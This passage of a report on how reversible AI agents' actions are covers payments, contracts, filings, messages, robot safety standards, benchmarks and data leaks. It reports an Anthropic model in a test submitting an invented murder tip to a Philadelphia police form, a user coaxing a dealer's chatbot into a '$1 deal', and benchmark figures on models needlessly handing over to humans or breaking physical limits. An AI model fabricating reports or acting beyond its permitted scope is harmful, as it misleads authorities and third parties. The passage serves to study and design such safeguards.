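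The user may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows every instruction but books a flight connection with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The law does not settle such cases in advance, and whether the ticket purchase binds the user is a separate question of contract law.

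The 120-day window for card payments does not mean they can all be classed as compensable, because much of that protection is for fraud and failed deliveries. It often doesn't cover an agent's own bad choice, which leaves the user with the merchant's refund policy.

### Where "irreversible" fits

"Irreversible" is a sensible default for wires, instant payments and stablecoin payments to outsiders. Some recipients will return the money, but a gate's rules can't depend on that, and a thief will have moved the money on. The label is too strict for a consumer's SEPA direct debit, which is compensable for eight weeks, and for a card order that the user can still cancel. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes a trade within a cancel window as "partially reversible", and a cancellable card order belongs in the same class.

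For most other card payments, reversibility depends on the merchant's terms. A hotel booking that can be cancelled for $30 until Friday is compensable until then and costly to reverse afterwards. An ACH credit is costly to reverse from the start, because even a valid reversal can fail.

Whether a payment can be reversed can depend more on the recipient than on the payment rail. If an agent wires $500 between two accounts that the firm controls, the firm can wire it back and lose only the fees. The same wire to a stranger may be impossible to recover. A gate therefore needs the rail, the recipient and any refund terms to classify a payment, and a tool label that says only "move funds" includes none of these.

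Designers can also create a recovery window when the payment system has none. *Quantifying Trust* proposes holding payments under set conditions before the seller receives them, with rules for claims and compensation. More simply, a firm can schedule its agent's wires for the next morning, which gives it a night to cancel them before they reach the bank.

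## Contracts, filings and promises made by an agent

Cancelling a payment does not cancel the agreement behind it. If the accountancy firm's assistant orders $2,000 worth of chairs and the firm stops the wire overnight, the supplier can still claim the $2,000 unless contract law gives the firm a way out of the order.

### How an agent's message binds its user

A contract usually forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. Courts mostly go by what a reasonable recipient would understand from the words, whatever the sender privately meant. A supplier who receives an order from a firm's email address can't tell whether a partner or a program wrote it.

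The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 removed most of the doubt in US law about whether programs can form contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, and a similar federal law applies there. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did, and a program can also form one with a person. According to the Act's official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

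The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, reached much the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, so for now this one is better evidence of how the law will develop than of how a court would rule.

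A company can also be liable for what its program tells a customer, even if no new contract is formed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

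Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts. It was based on negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to have reasonably relied on the statement, so a customer who knew the real policy would probably have lost.

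Newer cases about agents have often dealt with other questions. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The dispute concerned access to computers, so it leaves open whether a customer could get out of a purchase made by such an agent.

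### Mistakes the other side should have noticed

Even when an agent's message would normally bind the firm, a court may hold the contract void if the other side knew the message was a mistake. In the Singapore case *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com* (2005), an online shop priced laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them overnight, and the shop's software confirmed the orders automatically. The courts held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

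In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website told the chatbot to agree with everything, offered $1 for a large SUV, and got the chatbot to call the deal legally binding. The same reasoning would probably have protected the dealer, because the visitor could hardly have believed that the dealer meant it.

The rule is harder to apply when programs act on both sides, because a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's software cut off its market data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then began selling off the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when market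 data ran short. The trades went through at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing a term in Quoine's conditions that made filled orders irreversible, and won damages by four votes to one.

The majority treated the knowledge of the person who programmed B2C2's software as the relevant knowledge. It asked whether, up to the moment of the trades, the programmer had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and had meant to profit from that. It found that the programmer had not. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would have suspected a fault at once on seeing a price 250 times too high.

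The majority's test suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, as both sides' programs did. An agent built on a language model may choose a price that its developer never considered, so examining what the developer was thinking will usually reveal nothing about that price. UNCITRAL's model law is closer to Mance's approach. Under it, the other side can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and they knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The Quoine trades might well have failed that test.

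None of these rules helps with an ordinary-looking mistake. If the firm needed 12 chairs and its agent ordered 20, the firm can't escape the order, because the supplier would have no reason to suspect an error. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a rule that protects an individual who makes such a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. This rule does not protect a firm whose own program made the mistake.

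German law is more generous. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop because the shop's software had changed the price from €2,650 to €245. The court treated the corrupted figure like a slip of the pen. A seller who cancels on this ground must normally pay what the buyer lost by relying on the deal. The ruling may not cover an agent that chose the wrong figure but transmitted it correctly.

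### Getting out of a commitment

A designer can sort an agent's commitments by the ways out that the law provides.

| Way out | When it is available | Whose cooperation it needs | Class while it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing an offer | Usually until the other side accepts | Nobody's | Compensable, often at no cost |
| Cooling-off right | For a fixed period, for the contracts that a statute covers | Nobody's, since the seller must refund | Compensable |
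| Rescission (cancelling the contract) for mistake | Mainly if the other side knew or should have known | The other side's or a court's | Costly to reverse |
| Breaking the contract and paying damages | Until the firm has performed its side | A court's, if the sides disagree about the amount | Costly to reverse, unless the contract fixes the amount |

The chance to withdraw an offer can pass before the agent notices its mistake, because shops' software often accepts within seconds. Some offers can't be withdrawn for a set period. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who promises in a signed record to keep an offer for goods open is bound for the stated time, up to three months. An agent that adds "this quote is valid until Friday" to be helpful may therefore prevent the firm from withdrawing the quote before then, which would have been its easiest way out.

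**Cooling-off rights** are widest in the European Union, where consumers, but not business buyers, can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. Since June 2026, online traders have had to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function, which an agent could presumably use. The exceptions include custom-made goods, sealed hygiene products once opened, hotel rooms and car hire for specific dates, and most passenger transport.

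The US has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day rule covers certain sales at the buyer's home or at temporary premises, but not purchases made entirely online. Narrower rules cover some other purchases. For example, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books directly at least a week before departure.

Suppose the assistant books a non-refundable $420 hotel stay for a partner, two nights in June instead of May. The partner notices the mistake the next morning.

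1. The hotel's website accepted within seconds, so the firm has no offer left to withdraw.
2. In the EU, the cooling-off right excludes the booking twice over, because the firm is a business and the room is for specific dates. In California, hotels must allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the guest booked at least 72 hours before check-in. There the firm can get its $420 back, if it acts that morning.
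3. The hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake, since people do travel in June. The firm would have a better case if the assistant had written in the comments box that the guest was coming for a conference on May 14.
4. If the partner doesn't turn up, the hotel keeps the $420 and will rarely have any further claim.

The firm can still ask the hotel to move the dates. If the hotel refuses, the firm books a second room for May and is $420 worse off. The booking is compensable even though it is non-refundable, because the firm can offset the mistake at a cost the website stated in advance, provided a room is still free in May. A gate could let the assistant make such bookings up to a spending limit.

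An agreement that doesn't fix the cost of backing out should be in a higher class, even if it costs nothing to make. If the assistant promises a client that the firm will finish an audit by March 1 and the firm is late, the firm may owe the client for any foreseeable loss, such as a bank loan that falls through. The size of that loss depends on the client's affairs, which the assistant may know nothing about.

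Designers can also keep an agent's messages from binding anyone. English lawyers mark negotiating letters "subject to contract", which normally means that neither side is bound until both sign a formal agreement. Similarly, if every quote an agent sends depends on a partner's written approval, the firm has time to withdraw it, as long as the agent doesn't write the approval itself.

### Filings that stay on record

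A filing with an authority usually has no withdrawal period, and a correction goes on file next to the original. When a British company files a corrected version of a document at Companies House, the public register of companies, the first version normally stays on the register. Amended reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission also appear as new documents beside the old ones, so investors can see both the right figure and the company's original error.

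A correction to a filing sometimes works only if it is made before the authority acts. A US taxpayer who understates income can generally avoid the accuracy-related penalty, except in cases of fraud, by filing an amended return before the IRS first contacts them about an examination. The taxpayer can't know in advance how long they have, because the deadline depends on when the IRS makes contact.

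Mistaken reports about other people are harder to correct, because the person harmed may never learn of them. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crime unit, and federal law forbids them to tell the customer. If an agent reports an innocent customer, the bank can file an amended report, but the customer can't ask for one without knowing about the first. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* labels regulatory filings "irreversible", which is too strict for a tax return corrected in time but about right for a report on someone else.

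### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an AI model sent the police a tip about a murder it knew nothing about. In an automated test run by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the site's tip form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18.

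The model wrote that it might have information, and that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page around the time of the killing. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description of a perpetrator and the model left the name and contact fields empty. Nobody could have followed up the tip or learned from the sender that it was false.

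The site's system marked the tip as spam. It never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, then shut down the test process and added a validation step for future tests. The police heard about it on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they located the submission in the site's tip records. The police found no sign of a breach, but called the delay "unacceptable" and objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a witness.

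Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, lists sensitive forms submitted on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. In a separate case involving a tip, Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, though it said this explanation might change.

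The model's instructions contained a misclassification. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. A tip doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so a gate that stopped only the calls MCP counts as destructive would let it through, as it would an email. EffectWorld defines "destructive" more broadly, and under its definition the tip would have needed confirmation.

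The blast radius was one record, but the stakes could have been high. A detective might have spent days on the tip or used it to support suspicion of someone on that street. The spam filter prevented this, though officials did not explain why it caught the message. A more convincing tip with a plausible name attached might have passed the filter, so the small impact is weak evidence that submitting such forms is safe.

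Criminal law adds little protection here. In Pennsylvania, a person who pretends to give the police information about a crime commits an offence only if they know they have no such information, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. Blocking known cases is not enough, because the next sensitive form may belong to a child protection office or a court. A safer default would hold every form that goes to an authority unless a person has checked it.

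### Resignations, accusations, invitations and apologies

Some messages do their work simply by being sent. An email that resigns from a job ends the job, or starts the notice period.

In English law, an employee who has validly given notice cannot take it back unless the employer agrees, so a resignation sent by an agent can be hard to reverse. In *Omar v. Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), an employee had resigned aloud in the heat of the moment and soon wanted to stay. The appeal tribunal held that words of resignation count only if a reasonable listener would have thought them seriously meant, and sent the case back for a new hearing. Angry words may fail that test, but a polite email from the employee's own address would probably pass it, even if an agent sent it after misreading "draft my resignation" as an instruction to resign.

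**Accusations** can make the sender liable, though liability depends partly on who read them and whether the reader believed them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzling from a charity. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim.

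A public post is riskier. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. xAI's chatbot Grok had posted the statement on X, and the court attributed the post to the company. If an agent emails an accusation from its user's account, the email carries no warning about errors, so it looks more like the Hamburg post than the exchange with the journalist.

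**Invitations** are rarely legally binding, but withdrawing one means sending a second message to tell the guest they are no longer welcome. If the assistant invites a former client to the firm's dinner by mistake, letting the client attend may do the least harm.

An **apology** sent in someone's name may also admit fault. In England an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, and British Columbia bars courts from treating one as evidence of fault. Many US states protect much less, often only expressions of sympathy after an accident. If the firm apologised for an error in a client's accounts and later found that there was no error, the client's lawyer would still have the email.

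A message can cause social damage because of the way it was written. In February 2023 a college at Vanderbilt University sent students a message of consolation after a shooting at another university, ending with a note that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students were offended, although the message contained no false statement to correct. An associate dean apologised the next day, and staff involved stepped back from their duties during a review.

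### What a correction repairs

Psychologists have measured how well people discard information after a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke. They did this less often when the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

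Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 such studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections removed most of the misinformation's effect, leaving a small one (a correlation of about 0.05). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information. They worked less well after a delay, or when the false information had been repeated or people had thought its source credible.

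The evidence on false claims about people is mixed. In *Belief Echoes*, Emily Thorson (2016) told participants that a political candidate had taken money from a criminal, then corrected the claim. They accepted the correction but still liked the candidate less than participants who had never read the claim. In *Do False Allegations Persist?*, by Ullrich Ecker and Arielle Rodricks (2020), participants' stated impressions of a person largely recovered after a retraction. Both studies used invented strangers, so neither tested what happens when a manager reads an accusation against a colleague and has to go on working with that colleague.

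These findings suggest that a firm correcting an agent's message should send the correction quickly, from the same address, and explain how the mistake arose. "Our software sent this in error after misreading an instruction" gives the alternative cause that Johnson and Seifert's participants needed, while "please disregard my last email" leaves readers wondering what prompted the first message. On this evidence, the 72 days before anyone found the Philadelphia tip would have mattered much more than the nine days between finding it and telling the police.

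Correcting a mistaken belief is easier than undoing what people did because of it. An employer may accept that a resignation was a mistake and still refuse to take the employee back because it has already promised the job to somebody else. A sensible limit for messages like this is the lowest autonomy tier in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that lets an agent assist with actions. In the paper's example, a manager asks a tool to draft an email about a fee change, edits the draft, and sends it personally.

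## Severity classes for robots and other machines

When an agent controls a machine, its mistakes can injure people. Engineers were grading the severity of these injuries long before language models existed, and their standards do so partly by whether an injury is permanent.

### Severity categories in a military standard

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) sorts possible accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

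| Category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Harm that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
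| Negligible | Harm that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Permanence alone can change the severity category of environmental damage. Suppose a warehouse robot punctures a drum of solvent and causes significant damage. The accident is critical if crews can clean up the spill, and catastrophic if the solvent reaches groundwater that nobody can clean.

For injuries, the categories mix permanence with the number of people hurt. A worker who loses a thumb falls into the same category as three workers who recover fully in hospital.

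The standard then combines severity with probability. It ranks a catastrophic accident as at least medium risk, however improbable, unless the designers eliminate the hazard. The expected-loss calculations for deleted database rows had no such minimum, so a low enough probability could make any loss look small.

The standard also requires more rigorous development and testing of software that controls hazardous hardware when nobody can intervene. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, safety assessments must now cover autonomy and artificial intelligence.

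### The risk graph for machinery

ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the parts of a machine's controls that protect people. Its risk graph asks three questions, which IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains with examples:

- **Severity.** An injury is slight (S1) if it is normally reversible, and serious (S2) if it is normally irreversible or fatal. Assessors go by the usual course of healing.
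- **Frequency.** Exposure is frequent (F2) if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend over a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise it is F1.
- **Avoidance.** P1 means that a person can avoid the harm under certain conditions, and P2 that they scarcely can.

The answers give a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest):

| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
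|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, normally reversible | a | b | b | c |
| S2, normally irreversible | c | d | d | e |

Changing S1 to S2 always raises the result by two levels, while changing the answer on frequency or avoidance raises it by one, so permanence counts for as much as the other two together.

The level specifies how reliable a protective function must be, such as a sensor that stops the machine when someone opens a guard door. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, level d fewer than one, and level e fewer than one per ten million hours. A higher class requires a more reliable protective function, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each movement, as an agent's approval gate would.

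In one of IFA's examples, a powered gate can crush someone, but people are rarely in its way and can normally step clear, so its obstacle detection needs level c. A fast gate needs level d because nobody could move in time.

IFA's printing press example shows that experts can disagree about which level a safety function needs. At production speed, workers cannot avoid the rotating cylinders, so the function that stops them needs level d. During maintenance, other safeguards limit the speed, and the cylinders turn only while a worker holds a button. IFA assigns level c to the button's function because the worker can pull away from slow, predictable movement. The product standard for printing machines requires level d anyway, and IFA criticises the standard for ignoring the other safeguards.

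IFA's examples follow the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The current edition, from ISO (2023), keeps the graph.

### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades severity from S0 to S3, exposure to the situation from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. Controllability is how well the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time. The three grades combine to give either "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough, or a level from A to D.

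If none of the three grades is zero, adding them gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. For example, a steering fault that could kill (S3), in a common driving situation (E4), with little chance of the driver keeping control (C3), totals 10 and gets level D. If drivers could normally control the car (C2), it would get level C.

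ISO 26262 grades severity by the threat to life. S1 covers light and moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 injuries with uncertain survival or death. A lost finger is permanent but seldom life-threatening, so it could rank low in ISO 26262 although it is S2 in the machinery standard. In *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, LaRue and Ruiz (2025) also found no direct alignment between the risk levels of ISO 26262 and those of MIL-STD-882E, the military standard. A designer who combines these standards has to compare their definitions, as with "destructive" in the software schemes.

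### Carrying a hot pan past a child

Suppose someone tells a household robot to "take the pan to the table". The protective function to assess is the one that stops the robot when a person gets too close. The three questions in ISO 13849-1 still apply, although the standard was not written for home kitchens.

| Situation | Severity | Frequency | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm soup, slow robot, adult nearby | S1 | F1 | P1 | a |
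| Boiling soup, slow robot, adult nearby | S2 | F1 | P1 | c |
| Boiling soup, fast robot, adult nearby | S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| Boiling soup, slow robot, toddler on the floor | S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| Boiling soup, fast robot, busy restaurant kitchen | S2 | F2 | P2 | e |
| Cold empty pan, slow robot, arm strong enough to crush a hand | S2 | F1 | P1 | c |

The command is the same in every row, yet the required level ranges from a to e.

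Speed affects both how easily people can avoid a robot and how badly it can hurt them. A robot one metre away takes four seconds to reach someone at 0.25 metres per second, but only 0.7 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. If it weighs 60 kg, its kinetic energy rises from about 2 joules to 68 between those speeds, so a collision that would have caused a bruise could break a bone.

Even the cold pan can need level c, because a strong arm that traps a hand against the table can cause permanent damage, where a weak one may only pinch it.

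The toddler changes the result because a toddler is less able to avoid harm. IFA gives driverless transport vehicles P1 at 3 to 5 km/h because a pedestrian can generally step aside. That assumes the pedestrian notices the vehicle and understands the danger, but a toddler may not understand the danger of a pan and may reach for it.

The situation can change after the robot sets off. A single check before execution might approve a task because the kitchen is empty, and a child could crawl in ten seconds later. Physical actions therefore need to be checked throughout.

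### No backup, and no simple stop

Some physical actions are as reversible as moving a file. A robot that puts a chair in the wrong place can put it back. If it breaks an ordinary cup, the owner can buy another, so the action is compensable. But a designer cannot lower the severity class of breaking an heirloom or burning a child by saving a copy first, as they could for deleting a file.

Physical effects also continue after the command ends. Spilled oil spreads across the floor, and a pan left on a lit burner keeps heating. Even after the command is cancelled, the situation can get worse while someone decides what to do.

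Stopping a machine can cause harm. IFA describes several ways to stop a motor. "Safe torque off" cuts its power at once. "Safe stop 1" slows it before cutting the power, and "safe stop 2" slows it and then keeps the power on so the motor can resist outside forces. If a robot is holding a pan, cutting the power could let the arm drop unless a brake holds it. A gate that has closed on someone has to reverse, because stopping would leave the person trapped.

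*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) treats holding a load and stopping the arm as separate safety functions. In its example, the gripper's hold meets level d, while the arm's protective stop meets only level b. A stop function that depends on both the arm at level b and the gripper at level c reaches only level b.

If a robot is holding a pan of boiling soup above a child, even a reliable stop may leave the soup there. Backing away and setting the pan down might be safer, but this requires more movement from a robot that may have just made a mistake. The designer has to choose a safe state for each kind of load, since halting when unsure won't suit them all.

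### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 measures

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes to the standard, including a division of robots into two classes, a test of maximum force, and requirements for robots that share a workspace with people.

A Class I robot has moving parts weighing at most 10 kg, and it can move no faster than 250 mm per second and exert no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 5 kg. These limits apply to what the robot can physically do, so a robot that can exceed them does not qualify by having a software speed limit. Safety functions on Class I robots need only level b, while those on Class II robots generally need level d.

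According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every body area in a University of Mainz study. A 50-newton limit is much stricter than one based on permanent injury. However, the study tested adults, so it is weaker evidence about toddlers.

The limits also don't cover what the robot carries. A Class I robot could meet all three and still scald someone with hot soup. The part of the standard on complete robot applications (ISO, 2025) excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, as well as household use and places open to the public.

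### Tests of whether models recognise physical danger

The ASIMOV benchmarks, from Google DeepMind, test the models that direct robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark and studied written rules of safe behaviour placed in a model's prompt. Automatically amending one generated set of rules raised its alignment rate on the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

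For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built three tests:

- **Injury descriptions.** The 319 written scenarios draw on US emergency department reports. In one, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model chooses the likeliest injury and its severity, and judges how a proposed action would change the risk.
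- **Videos.** In 287 generated clips, a safe situation becomes dangerous. The model has to identify the risk and the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury.
- **Physical limits.** For 164 pairs of images and rules, the model has to point to objects that a particular robot can handle safely, for example without exceeding 10 kg per arm.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for an action's effect on safety and 66% for the severity of the remaining risk. In the test of physical limits, models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are poor evidence of what today's models can do.

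ASIMOV-2.0 rates severity as none, minor, moderate or severe, and does not score permanence separately. A broken leg that heals could therefore rank above a small permanent scar.

Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes this kind of test as necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions but does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

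*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring permanence. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images, all from generated videos. The model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. Recovering by itself is correct only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy.

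A decision counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies any risk, and proposes a suitable next step. For the sequences, the model also labels the situation as recoverable, recoverable with a new strategy, or unrecoverable, and this label gets its own score.

| Model | Correct recoverability label | Fully correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3% | 61.5% |
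| GPT-6 Astra | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.9% | 26.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 48.3% | 7.8% |

None of the five models labelled recoverability correctly much more than 60% of the time, and the model with the best label score got only 26.9% of its decisions fully correct. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 5.7%, but it handed over to a person in 22.2% of the cases the robot could have resolved.

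After Cui and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B extra training on safety examples, it stopped attempting recovery when a person was needed, but its rate of needless handovers rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

Recoverability in EmbodiSafety differs from permanence because it also depends on what the robot can do. In one task, an autoclave (a steriliser that uses pressurised steam) stays locked after the robot has tried the handle, the release button and the override key. The correct response is to stop trying and call a technician. Nothing is permanently damaged, but the response is the same as for an irreversible injury. Handing over to a human therefore covers both the cases this report classes as costly and those it classes as irreversible. Neither ASIMOV-2.0 nor EmbodiSafety scores the permanence of an injury separately from its danger.

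### When the instructions are open-ended

A machinery assessment begins by defining the machine's limits. According to IFA, these include its space, working life, intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This works for a printing press, which only prints. But the designer of a household robot cannot list every task in advance. A robot told to "tidy the kitchen" may come across knives, bleach and a sleeping cat.

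The standards' idea of failure is also too narrow for such a robot. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning systems, not the nominal performance of working ones (ISO, 2012). While tidying, the robot could put an aerosol can on a hot stove even if every motor and sensor worked as designed. A newer car standard, ISO 21448, addresses systems that work as built but perform inadequately, though it too starts from a defined function.

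The reliability figures are the hardest part to apply to language models. Engineers calculate a performance level from the failure rates of components, but a language model's error rate depends on the instruction and the scene, so a designer cannot simply assign level d to a model that determines whether a pan is safe to move. The levels remain useful for conventional hardware between the model and the motors, such as a force limiter or a distance sensor, because that hardware works the same way whatever the model outputs.

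The question about permanent injury carries over well because it doesn't depend on the task. Frequency and avoidance do depend on the task, so the robot has to estimate them on the spot, and the benchmarks suggest that models do not yet reliably turn such estimates into safe actions. In the EmbodiSafety sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk.

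A designer can avoid part of this problem by defining limits instead of tasks. The kitchen robot could carry anything under 2 kg and below 40°C at up to 250 mm per second, provided it isn't sharp, toxic or fragile. For hotter loads, a separate level d sensor would have to confirm that nobody was within a metre the whole way, and the designer would have to specify where the robot sets the pan down if someone approached. The drawback is that the robot would sometimes leave a hot pan on the stove because a child was nearby.

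## What can be undone after information is disclosed

Saving a copy of information before disclosing it does not make the disclosure reversible. Suppose an accountancy firm's AI assistant emails one client's tax file to another client. The firm still has the file, so a backup doesn't help. Even if the firm deletes the message from its own outbox, the recipient still has the file, any copies they made, and whatever they remember of it.

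### Passwords, addresses and diagnoses

What the firm can do next depends on what was in the file.

| Content | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The password to an online tax account | Replace it, in minutes | Anything someone read or changed with the old one |
| A bank account number | Open a new account and redirect payments | The work, and any fraud in the meantime |
| A plan to sell the client's business in June | Change the plan or announce it early | The recipient's head start until then |
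| A home address | None, short of moving | The address |
| A diagnosis, in a claim for medical expenses | None | The diagnosis |

Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless. If a client does this before anyone uses the leaked copy, they lose only a few minutes. A leaked plan for a sale can't be made secret again, but it stops being sensitive once the sale is public. A leaked diagnosis can remain sensitive for decades, and could still cause the client to lose a job twenty years later.

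The firm may also be able to contain the disclosure by agreement. If the file went to an accountant it works with regularly, it can ask that person to delete it unread. European data protection authorities accept in their guidance that an organisation with good reason to trust the recipient to return or destroy the data may conclude that the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. It still counts as a breach. The firm depends on the recipient's goodwill and can't check that every copy is gone, so a disclosure like this is difficult to reverse at best.

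A single file can hold everything in the table. A gate should then go by the item that is hardest to make good.

### How fast people find leaked keys

Researchers know most about leaked passwords and API keys (codes that give one program access to another), because they can plant a key and watch who uses it.

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, spent almost six months from October 2017 searching for exposed keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To see how long a developer has to correct a mistake, they published a known string once a minute for a day and timed how long it took to appear in GitHub's search results. The median was 20 seconds and the slowest took over four minutes. The test measured how soon someone could find an exposed key, but it did not measure how soon thieves actually do.

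Among the real leaks that the study also tracked, about 6% of the secrets were gone within an hour of detection, over 12% within a day and 19% after 16 days. GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file, and none of the monitored projects had rewritten that history, so anyone could still retrieve the deleted secrets.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, a firm building a monitoring service for code projects, put a working AWS key in each of 75 private projects and made each project public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Outsiders first used a key after 6 minutes and used the keys 139 times in all, including 38 times after the project was private again. One operation accounted for 126 of the uses and only checked that the keys worked. Another visitor listed the machines and databases in the account.

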